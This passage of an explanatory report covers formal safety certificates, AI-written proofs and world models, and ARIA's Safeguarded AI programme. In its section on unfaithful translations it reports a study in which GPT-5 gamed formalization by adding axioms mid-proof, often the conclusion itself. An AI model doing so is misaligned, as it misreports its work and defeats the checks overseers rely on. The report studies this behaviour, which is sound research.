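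*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) uses a different inequality, in which the bound on risk shrinks exponentially with the distance from danger. Suppose a function starts at −10, falls by 0.5 per step on average, and is at least 0 in every dangerous state. If each step's change also lies within a fixed interval of length 4, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most e^(−2.5), about 0.08. The method can also search for a controller and its certificate together.

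### Training a network to be the certificate

People may be unable to write down a suitable function for a large system. In the revised thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann warns that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests instead training a second neural network to serve as the certificate.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA partly funded, did this for digital circuits. One example is a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, drains to 0 and starts again. Part of the specification is that the buffer is full infinitely often. The certificate is a neural network whose output falls at every step in which the buffer isn't full. It outputs 14 just after the buffer was full, 8 when the buffer is empty and 1 when it is full again. The output can't fall forever, so the buffer must become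 full infinitely often.

The method works in a loop:

1. Simulate the circuit from random states and record pairs of successive states.
2. Train the network until its output falls on every recorded step where it should. The loss for such a step is max(0, V(next) − V(now) + ε), which is zero only if V falls by at least ε.
3. Round the network's weights to fixed precision, and have a solver search all possible steps for one that breaks the rule.
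4. If the solver finds such a step, add it to the data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the circuit satisfies the specification for unlimited time.

The networks had hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task, and it completed 180. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57. The method failed mainly on a video circuit, where training got stuck on all ten tasks. The better commercial tool solved all ten.

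On 97% of the tasks, the solver took longer to check the certificate than training took to find it, which was usually less than five minutes. Checking was still easier than the original problem, because the solver had to consider only one step of the circuit at a time instead of every possible history. But the solver is a large program, so a bug in it could let a false certificate through. If the solver also produced a proof of its answer, a much smaller program could check that proof.

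### AI proof search in 2026

AI systems can also search for ordinary proofs in a theorem prover such as Lean. Lean's *kernel*, which checks each step, works the same way however the proof was found. In September 2026, AI agents finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved on paper in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with a platform that kept a shared graph of the statements still to prove and occasional instructions from one researcher.

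Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a second run without the platform or the researcher's direction. The agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They organised the rest of the work themselves through a shared database.

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

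| Proof | AI agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |

No one will read all 43 million lines, but people can trust the result without doing so. The checking was also stricter than human review had been. Axiom found 34 places where the formal proof had to depart noticeably from the published one. The most serious concerned a faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes an alternative that avoids this argument.

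### From theorems to hospitals

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, has said the result teaches us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result does show what AI systems can now formalise. A safety proof for a hospital would probably need far less ingenuity than either theorem, so its length and difficulty no longer look like the main obstacle.

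More importantly, both projects followed published proofs of theorems that nobody seriously doubted, whereas a claim about a new controller may be false. If it is, a search for a proof can run indefinitely, so a second search should look for a counterexample at the same time, as in the neural method.

Mathematicians also had a large library of formal definitions to build on, whereas formal work on physical systems has less to start from. The vancomycin proof by Daggitt and colleagues is a rare example of such work in a general-purpose theorem prover, and GPT-5's success with KeYmaera X covered only five problems.

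The biggest difference is in the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library. A statement that a particular hospital is safe has no library version to check against. It includes the whole world model, which may run to thousands of lines, and it changes whenever the hospital does.

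### What a certificate may fail to do

We usually search for certificates of one form, and a safe system may have none of that form. For the original battery, suppose we consider only certificates that are linear in k during the cut. The best is V(k) = k/5, which gives a bound of 0.2, so the hospital can't show that it meets its limit of 0.1. The best quadratic certificate takes the values 1/11, 2/11, 4/11, 7/11 and 1, and its bound of about 0.091 shows that the hospital meets the limit.

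Using a more general form of certificate makes the search more likely to succeed but slower. Abate and colleagues prove that every finite system has a certificate with the exact probability, but it may be too complicated to find. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) describes a type of certificate that exists for every Markov chain that satisfies a temporal property with probability 1, but its search algorithm is for a less powerful type.

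Relaxing the rules for certificates is another way to find more of them, but it can make the certificates unsound. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026), in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, discuss a loop that starts with x = 0 and runs until x is negative. The first pass sets x to −4 with probability 1/4, the second sets it to −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. On average, x falls by 1 in every pass, because each possible drop is twice as large as the previous one and half as likely. If certificates were allowed to be negative, x would therefore certify that the loop ends with probability 1. In fact, it ends with probability at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

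Takisaka and colleagues prove that a weaker requirement is safe if the certificate is a polynomial and the program draws its random numbers from bounded ranges. On 170 test programs, this raised the share their tool could verify by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points. Their counterexample also shows that even a small checker needs a proof that the rule it applies is sound.

A certificate may also be too large to store or check. A table of V for the hospital with 20 different batteries would need an entry for every joint state, and a branch-and-bound tree can double in size with each extra neuron. A formula or a small network is much shorter than a table, but the checker has to reason about all states at once, which is why the solver took so long on the circuits.

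Finally, a certificate proves only a specific written statement about a specific model and controller. Ammann points out that anyone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. If the hospital's supplier retrains the controller after the proof, the old certificate still passes its check, but it describes a network that the hospital no longer uses. Including a digital fingerprint of the network in the certificate would reveal this mismatch, but not a mistake in the world model, such as the half-hourly supply in the faulty translation.

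## Models written by AI and audited by people

A proof about a wrong model can still be valid, so somebody has to find the model's mistakes another way. That is harder when an AI system writes the model, because the auditors, such as hospital staff, must then judge thousands of lines that none of them wrote.

### Learning a program from observations

An AI system can write a world model from its own experience. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, used GPT-4 to write a Python program that predicts the result of each action and the reward it brings. Their system works in a loop:

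1. It takes some random actions and records the state before and after each one.
2. GPT-4 receives a sample of these records and writes a program that should reproduce them.
3. The system runs the program on all the records and sends any wrong predictions back to GPT-4, which repairs the code.
4. A separate planner uses the program to choose further actions, which produce new records.

The language model writes the simulation but doesn't run it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that people can then inspect the code, replay it exactly and verify it independently.

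In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn the game with two boxes. GPT-4, which wrote the model, probably knew Sokoban already, but this alone doesn't explain the result. A language model that chose each move directly solved only about 15% of basic levels, and WorldCoder also learned a version to which the researchers had added teleporters. Writing the model cost about $15.

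WorldCoder assumes a deterministic world. It also favours programs in which the goal is reachable, which encourages exploration but is the wrong bias for a safety proof. If the goal were to charge the ambulance and the system's records included no long power cut, it could favour a model in which charging is harmless.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, added chance by combining hundreds of small programs. Each covers one rule, such as "a player who touches a skull dies", and gives a probability to every possible next value. The system raises each program's probability to a power θ, the program's weight, and multiplies the results:

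p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

For the battery, one program might give probability 0.9 to a fall of 2 kWh in the next hour and 0.1 to a fall of 4 kWh. Another might give 0.2 and 0.8. With weights 1 and 2 as exponents, the products are 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, which normalize to combined probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. The system fits the weights to its records and deletes programs with very low weights.

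The language model writes ordinary Python, and the system adds the noise afterwards. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found this much more effective than asking the model for probabilistic programs, presumably because its training data contains far more Python. Any new modelling language designed for AI authors will have the same disadvantage, since little of it will appear in training data.

They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must get past enemies to reach a key. Their agent learned to collect the key after a demonstration of under 1,000 frames that scored no points. A standard reinforcement learning method had still scored nothing after 20 million steps, although it eventually far outperformed their agent on the simpler game Pong.

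The model predicted the whole next observation correctly on only 31% of randomly chosen frames. Rules that excluded impossible scenes raised the agent's successes from two in nine attempts to five in nine but barely changed this accuracy. A general accuracy score can therefore fail to reflect the errors that matter for a particular use. The model also treats the features of a scene as independent of each other given the history, so it would underestimate the risk that a single fault cuts power to two wards.

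WorldCoder's model of the same game had fewer than 100 lines of code, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000. But the shorter model allowed the player to fly and included bullets that don't exist in the game. People could, however, find these mistakes by reading the code. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) examined leading neural-network world models and found that none solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment's dynamics.

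### Writing a program from a description

A hospital can't let an AI system learn about power cuts by trial and error, so the world model would have to come largely from documents and interviews. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to turn short stories about sports matches into probabilistic programs. Llama first translates the observations and questions into code, using functions it hasn't yet defined. Then it describes the relevant background in English, lists which quantities depend on which, and writes the missing functions. The system accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer.

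The researchers compared the programs' answers with people's. In one experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of three sports and judged the athletes' strength and their chances in future matches. In a second, another 80 people read only brief explanations. In a third, 20 people read stories with details that other participants had made up, such as an athlete who takes an energy drink. The programs' answers were about as close to people's as the answers from one half of the participants were to those from the other half. Llama's direct answers were mostly further away, especially in the third experiment.

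When the researchers read the code, they found mistranslations. In the English background, a canoe team's result sometimes depended on its members' average speed, but the program didn't compute an average. The programs also often failed to carry an injury forward to later matches until the researchers supplied functions for the order of events. Agreement with people is also a weak standard for a safety model, since most people get Mossel's die puzzle wrong.

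More recent systems use code for only part of the world model. *OPINE-World* (2026) uses English notes for rules it has only partly learned, assigns probabilities to uncertain objects, and plans with a Python program. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains a visual world's rules as code, and a video model generates the images.

### Models that run but may be wrong

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether a model that runs is also faithful to its description. They gave five language models the rules of nine small games and had each write every game three times as a decision process with several players, some of whom may not see the whole state. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that probabilities add up to 1, but only 28 exactly matched the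 researchers' reference model.

In the table, coverage is the share of the reference model's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference model supports.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 |
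| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 |

These figures overstate the errors because two correct models can differ in structure. The battery's 11-state chain and its merged 7-state version give the same risk but could count as a mismatch. Djaffal and colleagues plan to compare models up to bisimulation, which would remove this problem. They switched off the language models' extended reasoning for the games, so the best current systems may do better.

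Some mismatches were plain mistakes, however. In one game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the rules excluded and produced a model with 101 states. All 135 game models, including this one, passed an automated check for required and forbidden elements.

In 11 open-ended scenarios about topics such as scarce resources and safety, four of the five language models left out expected structure more often than they added unexpected structure. Omissions are usually the greater danger for a safety proof, because a world model that leaves out a way for the battery to fail can't be a sound abstraction, while one that allows too many events may still be.

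### Unfaithful translations of premises

Translation into logic has the same weakness. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or disprove a conclusion. When a model did both jobs in one pass, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of its files. But Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the axioms, so it would accept a file that lists the conclusion as an axiom.

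The researchers therefore looked for unfaithful translations in several ways. In one test, they asked the models to prove a claim and, separately, its opposite. If both proofs succeed, at least one translation is wrong or the original premises contradict each other. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems in the larger set, mostly because the problems themselves were faulty. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find an honest proof.

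In another test, the model had to finalise its translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 still added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a first attempt had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage, which such a comparison can't reveal. In one problem it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max *adores*, and a second language model acting as judge missed the error.

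Error rates depend heavily on the task and on what the researchers count as correct. In the planning benchmark that Dantas and Nowroozi reviewed, at most 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer on about 86% of the larger problem set, but a right answer doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. These figures don't give an error rate for a hospital model, but they show that successful compilation is weak evidence of faithfulness.

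### Testing a specification with examples

Only the people who want a system can finally settle whether its specification is right, as Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, emphasises. Software can still help them find mistakes. Lahiri describes two tests that use a set of example inputs with correct outputs:

- A specification is *sound* for these examples if it accepts all of them.
- Its *completeness* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, where a program produces the wrong outputs by altering the correct ones.

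Suppose the hospital's specification requires the battery to hold at least 2 kWh whenever the ventilators are running. It accepts every good history, so it is sound. But it also accepts a history altered so that the controller switches the ventilators off.

Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements. The automated test found the gap, and the fix was to require the result to contain *all* the common elements.

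The test depends on which examples someone chooses. A system called TiCoder looks for the most informative ones. It generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

The same method could catch the error in the mistranslated battery model. One candidate might give the supply a 50% chance of returning every hour, while another gives it the same chance every half-hour. The first predicts that 25 in 100 power cuts will last longer than two hours, and the second predicts about 6. An engineer can check the hospital's records to find the right figure. But if every candidate contains the same mistake, their predictions will match and the engineer won't be asked to check.

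### Can people read formal specifications?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic, saying that people can understand it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann reviewed 25 papers that made this claim about formal specifications. None of the papers had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

They then ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's moves. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins the game, some such plans lose, or no plan can meet it.

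Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores. The length and depth of the formulas had no significant effect either, although all of them were short compared with specifications for a real robot.

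Participants also tended to approve specifications, both valid ones and ones that allowed blue to lose. This bias is especially bad for a safety audit because it lets unsafe specifications through. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Siu and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found better results on easier tasks. Students on a course about the specification language Z recognised its symbols 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Other studies found that computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real things. A label such as `empty` could have this effect, since readers may assume its meaning without checking the definition.

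People can still audit formal models to some extent. Software can answer the question in the capture-the-flag experiment. Given the rules of the game and a definition of winning, a model checker can determine whether every permitted plan wins. Auditors should spend their time on questions that no verifier can settle, such as whether the definition of winning is right. TiCoder's results suggest that people do much better when they judge concrete cases, though its participants were professional developers and the programs were small. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

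### CatColab and structured storage

CatColab, the modelling platform that Baez mentioned for its use of double categories, runs in a web browser and comes from the Topos Institute, a non-profit research organisation. A modeller first chooses a *logic*, such as the one for causal loop diagrams or for stock-and-flow diagrams. The logic determines which elements a model may contain and how they may connect. In a causal loop diagram of the hospital, a positive arrow could lead from "patients on ventilators" to "power drawn", and a negative arrow from "power drawn" to "charge".

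The software stores a model's elements and connections as data and lets several people edit it at once. It can search a causal loop diagram for feedback loops, or interpret suitable diagrams as differential equations and simulate them. These analyses help people understand a model but don't prove it safe. A causal loop diagram can't express the limit of 0.1, because its arrows are labeled with signs, not probabilities.

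Storing models as structured objects also makes them easier for programs to edit. Stored as a tree, the formula G[0,4] (c ≥ 2) consists of the operator "always", an interval and an inequality, so a program can change the interval without searching through a string of characters. The translation method in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) represents signal temporal logic formulas this way. If every mention of the charge points to a single definition, an engineer can also rename it without breaking anything.

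Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA's programme describes a larger system in which AI agents and people would work on a shared structure of models, specifications and proofs. The plan includes merging changes by meaning, as discussed earlier. Structured editing works for diagrams in CatColab, but a tool for safety cases would also have to handle probabilities and certificates.

### Readable and efficient at once

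No single notation is likely to suit both people and machines, because nobody can read the large decision diagrams that suit a model checker, and a verifier can't use English. More plausibly, a single stored model can have several views, such as a diagram for a nurse, equations for an engineer and a compact encoding for the verifier.

This works only if the views agree. If a language model writes the English summary, it may describe a better model than the one in the file. An ordinary program with fixed rules is safer, but the hospital then has to trust that program too. The capture-the-flag experiment showed that translating a formula into English isn't enough, so a useful view has to present what the model implies.

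For the battery, a tool could report that the proof holds as long as the supply returns with probability at least 0.438 each hour. An electrician can compare that number with the hospital's records without reading any code.

Views can't show what a model leaves out. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a procedure that could help, but they haven't yet carried it out. People read only the original description and mark which features a model must include, may include or must not include. Hospital staff could likewise list every way they know the hospital could lose power before they see the AI system's model. They could then compare the model with their list, and would have less reason to approve it just because it looks complete.

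## ARIA's attempt at a shared modelling language

ARIA has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began by trying to find one language for all these kinds of model. Dalrymple, its first director, said in April 2024 that most of the plan depended on progress in this work.

### The argument of the 2024 thesis

Dalrymple argued for the language in four steps:

1. A safety proof relies on a world model, so teams of people must audit the model.
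2. Auditors have to read the model and a verifier has to reason about it, so the language must be both readable and formal.
3. No fixed vocabulary can cover the world, because its complexity is endless.
4. The designers should therefore build a framework in which people and AI systems can define vocabularies as they need them.

He calls such a vocabulary an *ontology*, a list of the kinds of things there are and how they can be related. For the hospital, it might include "battery", "ward" and "supplies power to". The framework is a *meta-ontology*. Differential equations are one example. They provide the concept of a rate of change, and the user decides whether c is a charge or the concentration of a drug.

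To support his claim about fixed vocabularies, Dalrymple cites Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which advises AI researchers to build in methods that can discover complexity rather than their own picture of the world. The methods Sutton had in mind were search and learning, so his essay supports the plan only if AI systems do much of the modelling. Dalrymple expects them to do so under the supervision of human experts.

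The four steps support a single framework only with the further premise that the causes of harm cross from one field to another. Dalrymple's examples are a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity and vaccine research that changes the course of an epidemic. Without this premise, differential equations and Markov chains could each serve in their own fields.

In his call for proposals, he described a much larger goal, in which the framework would eventually hold one composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of AI systems would use this model to stop one another from taking dangerous actions. The parts of such a large model would need something in common.

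### The comparison with Codd

Dalrymple hoped the language could have an effect like that of the relational model, which Edgar Codd published at IBM in 1970. Before Codd, programmers had to know how a database stored its records and follow links from one record to the next. Their programs stopped working if somebody reorganised the storage. Codd proposed treating all data as tables, with a few operations that turn tables into other tables. In SQL, a query language based on his model, a user describes the result she wants, such as every ward whose battery holds less than 4 kWh, and the software works out how to find it.

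The relational model has no built-in vocabulary. A hospital can define a table of batteries and a library can define a table of loans, and both can use the same software. Dalrymple wants a meta-ontology to have this property. But the entries in Codd's tables are definite values, such as 10 kWh. In ARIA's language, an entry might be a probability distribution or a differential equation, and a user might query whether the probability that the battery empties is at most 0.1.

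Ammann repeats the comparison in the 2026 thesis and adds that the heaviest users will be AI agents. An SQL database can already reject an entry that breaks a rule, such as a negative charge. Ammann wants to combine this check with proof checking in a single operation, so that the database could refuse a change to the hospital model unless it came with a proof that the battery still met its limit.

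ARIA's task is much harder than Codd's. His paper had 11 pages, and a computer can answer every query in his algebra in finite time, whereas no algorithm can answer every question in a language as expressive as the one ARIA wants. Even though Codd's theory was simpler, no company sold a database that used SQL until 1979.

### What the language should be able to do

The April 2024 call lists 22 kinds of system, counting each separately, that the language should ideally represent. Most appear in earlier sections. The rest include mean-field games, in which each of a great many players responds to the average behaviour of the others, and the diffusion models that generate images.

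Models should be able to combine three kinds of uncertainty: probability, nondeterminism and *partiality*. Partiality means that a model may give no result, for example because a computation never ends. Suppose a hospital model predicts an empty battery in 6% of power cuts and gives no result for another 1%. A safety proof has to count that 1% as harmful, so the upper bound on the probability of harm in a power cut is 7%.

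Dalrymple's thesis mentions a construction that combines probability, nondeterminism and partiality. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli found it in theoretical computer science, and Kosoy and Appel independently found much the same structure while working on AI safety. But like the convex powerset, it isn't commutative. Researchers at a workshop in December 2023 asked whether variable names could solve this problem. In 2024, Liell-Cock and Staton solved it for probability and nondeterminism, but not for partiality, by giving names to Knightian choices. This is probably the programme's clearest example of a question leading to a usable answer.

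The call also describes three ways to combine models, including models of different kinds:

| Combination | Battery example |
|---|---|
| One system switches between modes | The battery supplies the wards only, or the wards and the ambulance |
| Systems exist side by side and must agree at a shared boundary | The battery and the wards' equipment agree on voltage and current |
| One system's behaviour sets another's parameters | The number of patients on ventilators determines how much power the wards draw |

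The language should be able to express claims about probabilities at different times across a range of conditions. For example, for every r from 0.438 to 1, the probability that the battery is empty after five hours is at most 0.1. The language should also support at least two kinds of proof certificate and allow more to be added.

Dalrymple wanted to allow models with infinitely many states, and even infinitely many dimensions. His thesis requires only that the set of states be *σ-compact*, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. In the real numbers, a compact piece is a closed and bounded set, so the closed intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover the whole line. The condition fits his plan to prove a claim about infinitely many states by reducing it to finitely many claims about compact pieces. A numerical certificate could then settle each of these claims.

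### The 22 projects

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of this theoretical work and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It estimated that a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, would cost £1.9 million. Dalrymple asked each team to solve one problem that a full solution might depend on, rather than produce a complete design. A confidential survey twice a year would help show whether teams were using each other's results. He expected the work to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation and with one lead author.

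ARIA's list of projects has 22 entries. Judging by their titles, they fall into five groups, though several could belong to more than one:

| Approach | Project leaders | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Composing systems | Myers; Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Gambino; Corfield; Master and Mihejevs | 1 of 6 |
| Probability and other uncertainty | Staton; Kammar; Zanasi; Kosoy | 3 of 4 |
| Specification languages and logics | Capucci; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Sobocinski; Yoshida | 1 of 4 |
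| Verification and certificates | Abate; Giacobbe; Calinescu; Rajani and Orchard; Silva; Gogioso | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing and simplifying models | Bonchi; Rosas | 0 of 2 |

Kavvos's team at Bristol studies *event structures*, models that record which events must happen before others and which can't both happen. They would suit the hospital's fuel order, which finance can't pay for until facilities confirms delivery.

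ARIA marks seven projects as closed, which may only mean that their contracts ended. One of them is Kammar's project on quasi-Borel spaces, which was called "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", although the programme's core theory is now DOTS.

### The plan changes in November 2025

Myers was supposed to integrate the teams' formalisms into one language. John Baez, who invented some of the mathematics involved, called this a huge job on his blog, Azimuth. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), he reported that Dalrymple had changed the plan and would concentrate on three things:

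- A *categorical core*, which is software for programming with concepts from category theory. Baez thought that Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build it.
- DOTS, as the general framework for composition.
- Example applications. One is Jade Master's work on *coloured* Petri nets, whose tokens carry data. A token for a fuel order could carry the number of litres, for example.

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a definition about 300 pages long by September 2026. According to Baez, all but a few of the other teams were cut off from the main project and could do whatever they wanted.

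Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for any errors. ARIA's list still marks 15 projects as active, which is consistent with his account because a team can keep its funding without contributing to the definition. Under the original call, the second phase was already meant to move from exploration to one solution. But Dalrymple had expected that solution to draw on all the teams' work, and most of that work will now stay separate. This suggests the formalisms were harder to combine than he had hoped.

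ARIA made a larger cut in the same month, when it dropped a plan to give £18 million to a single institution to adapt leading AI models for the programme. The adapted models were meant to write world models in the new language, search for proofs and train controllers that would pass verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before the deadline and moved the money to tools.

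For proof search, this decision looks good in hindsight, because within a year general-purpose AI agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. The case for it is weaker in world modelling, because AI companies can't train their models on a language that nobody has released. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that even Lean is scarce in training data, and that language models have had more success with more common languages. AI agents have since written tens of millions of lines of Lean, so scarcity doesn't necessarily prevent them from using a language. But they had a large public library of Lean to build on, and ARIA's language will start without one.

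Dalrymple proposes releasing the tools as open source and letting AI companies use them for training. When an AI system has to produce a proof, a small trusted checker can give it feedback, and this checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases. Such training should make AI systems better at proving things in the new language, but it won't teach them to judge whether a world model accurately describes a real hospital.

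### The 2026 thesis and the turn to cybersecurity

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, and he became a technical adviser. According to ARIA's programme page, the theory teams' contracts, funding and objectives did not change. But ARIA cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems, such as supply chains, and let the existing projects finish.

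Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps the goal of a shared modelling language. She wants a common substrate in which people can express, combine and refine specialised modelling languages, and she argues that choosing any one existing language would limit what the programme could be used for. She is betting on category theory because Petri nets, string diagrams, hybrid automata and electronic circuits are all diagrams in the category-theoretic sense, collections of objects related by specific rules.

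The purpose has changed more than the design. The 2024 plan was to build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified safeguards. Ammann now considers a timely consensus less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. Her thesis omits the goal of one composite model for humanity's safety, which was the strongest reason for having only one framework.

Cybersecurity comes first. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken far too much work for large systems, but she expects AI to change that. ARIA's funding call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which teams will develop in eight-week cycles. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI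 - Cybersecurity* (2026), each team building such software can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The upper figure equals the maximum that ARIA offered for all the theoretical work in its first year.

Software is a sensible place to look for early results, but it will test the shared language only lightly. A program's state is discrete, and its programming language often already has a precise meaning. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for internet connections. Its proof would need assumptions about attackers and hardware, but probably no epidemic models or differential equations. Existing theorem provers can handle much of this work, so a successful firewall would be little evidence that power engineers and epidemiologists can combine their models.

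Ammann plans to move on to systems that include hardware, physical processes and random surroundings as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027, and she hasn't yet decided whether to open another call for applications that year.

### What has appeared

Dalrymple said in a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that the definition would be hundreds of pages long and come out in September. ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed it as an "intended output" in late September, and no public version seems to have appeared since.

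Parts of the theory are public. Libkind and Myers published the first full statement of DOTS in May 2025, and later papers added assume-guarantee rules, clocks for random systems and a logic for specifications. The definition would have to join these parts and settle questions the papers leave open, such as how a specification with a probability limit attaches to a composed model. In a seminar talk in August 2026, Nachmany still cited the 2025 paper as the reference for DOTS.

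The software is at an earlier stage. Dalrymple described a proof assistant called Kolm, whose code is on GitHub. Kolm is mainly a decentralised database in which many AI agents can work on one very large proof while the software checks each addition. The developers plan to make Kolm usable from within Lean and to let it import results that Lean has already checked. Dalrymple said that there were no world-modelling tools to try yet, and he expects useful ones at the end of 2027.

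Some related software already works, including CatColab and IMP, but these are separate programs. Nobody can yet take an epidemic model from CatColab, combine it with an imprecise probability from IMP and check a proof about the result.

### One language or several

Instead of adopting a shared language, each field could keep its own, with translators between them. Translating each of the 22 kinds of system directly into every other would take 22 × 21 = 462 translators. Translating through a common language would take 44, one in each direction for each kind. The advantage is much smaller for a single project. A hospital model that uses four languages needs 12 direct translators or 8 through a common language, and one that uses three needs 6 either way.

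A safety proof also requires a proof that each translator is sound. Suppose a translator converts the hourly battery model into one in which the supply can return at any moment, while keeping the 1/2 chance of its return within each hour. The probability of an empty battery then falls from 0.0625 to about 0.031. If the hospital's limit were 0.05, the original model would fail and the translated one would pass.

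ULTIMATE and Vehicle pass only numbers or single requirements from one model or tool to another, which avoids the need for general translation. These methods work today, but only for the connections their designers planned.

DOTS, ARIA's compromise between the two options, is closer to a set of common rules for many languages than to one universal language. Moore machines and Petri nets keep their own notations, and DOTS prescribes only the rules for composing and comparing systems. It doesn't create any translators, so someone still has to define each one and prove that it respects composition.

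Even common rules may not suit every kind of model. CatColab has a similar aim, and until recently it treated every model as a structure made of categories. This works for a causal loop diagram, where an arrow from "patients on ventilators" to "power drawn" and another from "power drawn" to "charge" combine into an indirect influence. But Patterson (2026) writes in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories* that many quantitative models, including systems of ordinary differential equations and stock-and-flow diagrams, cannot usefully be treated this way. He proposes adding a simpler kind of model based on sets. The framework can apparently include these models without being rebuilt, which counts in its favour. However, the models that didn't fit are among the most common in science, and each new kind of model reduces what all of them have in common.

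### Modelica and the Semantic Web

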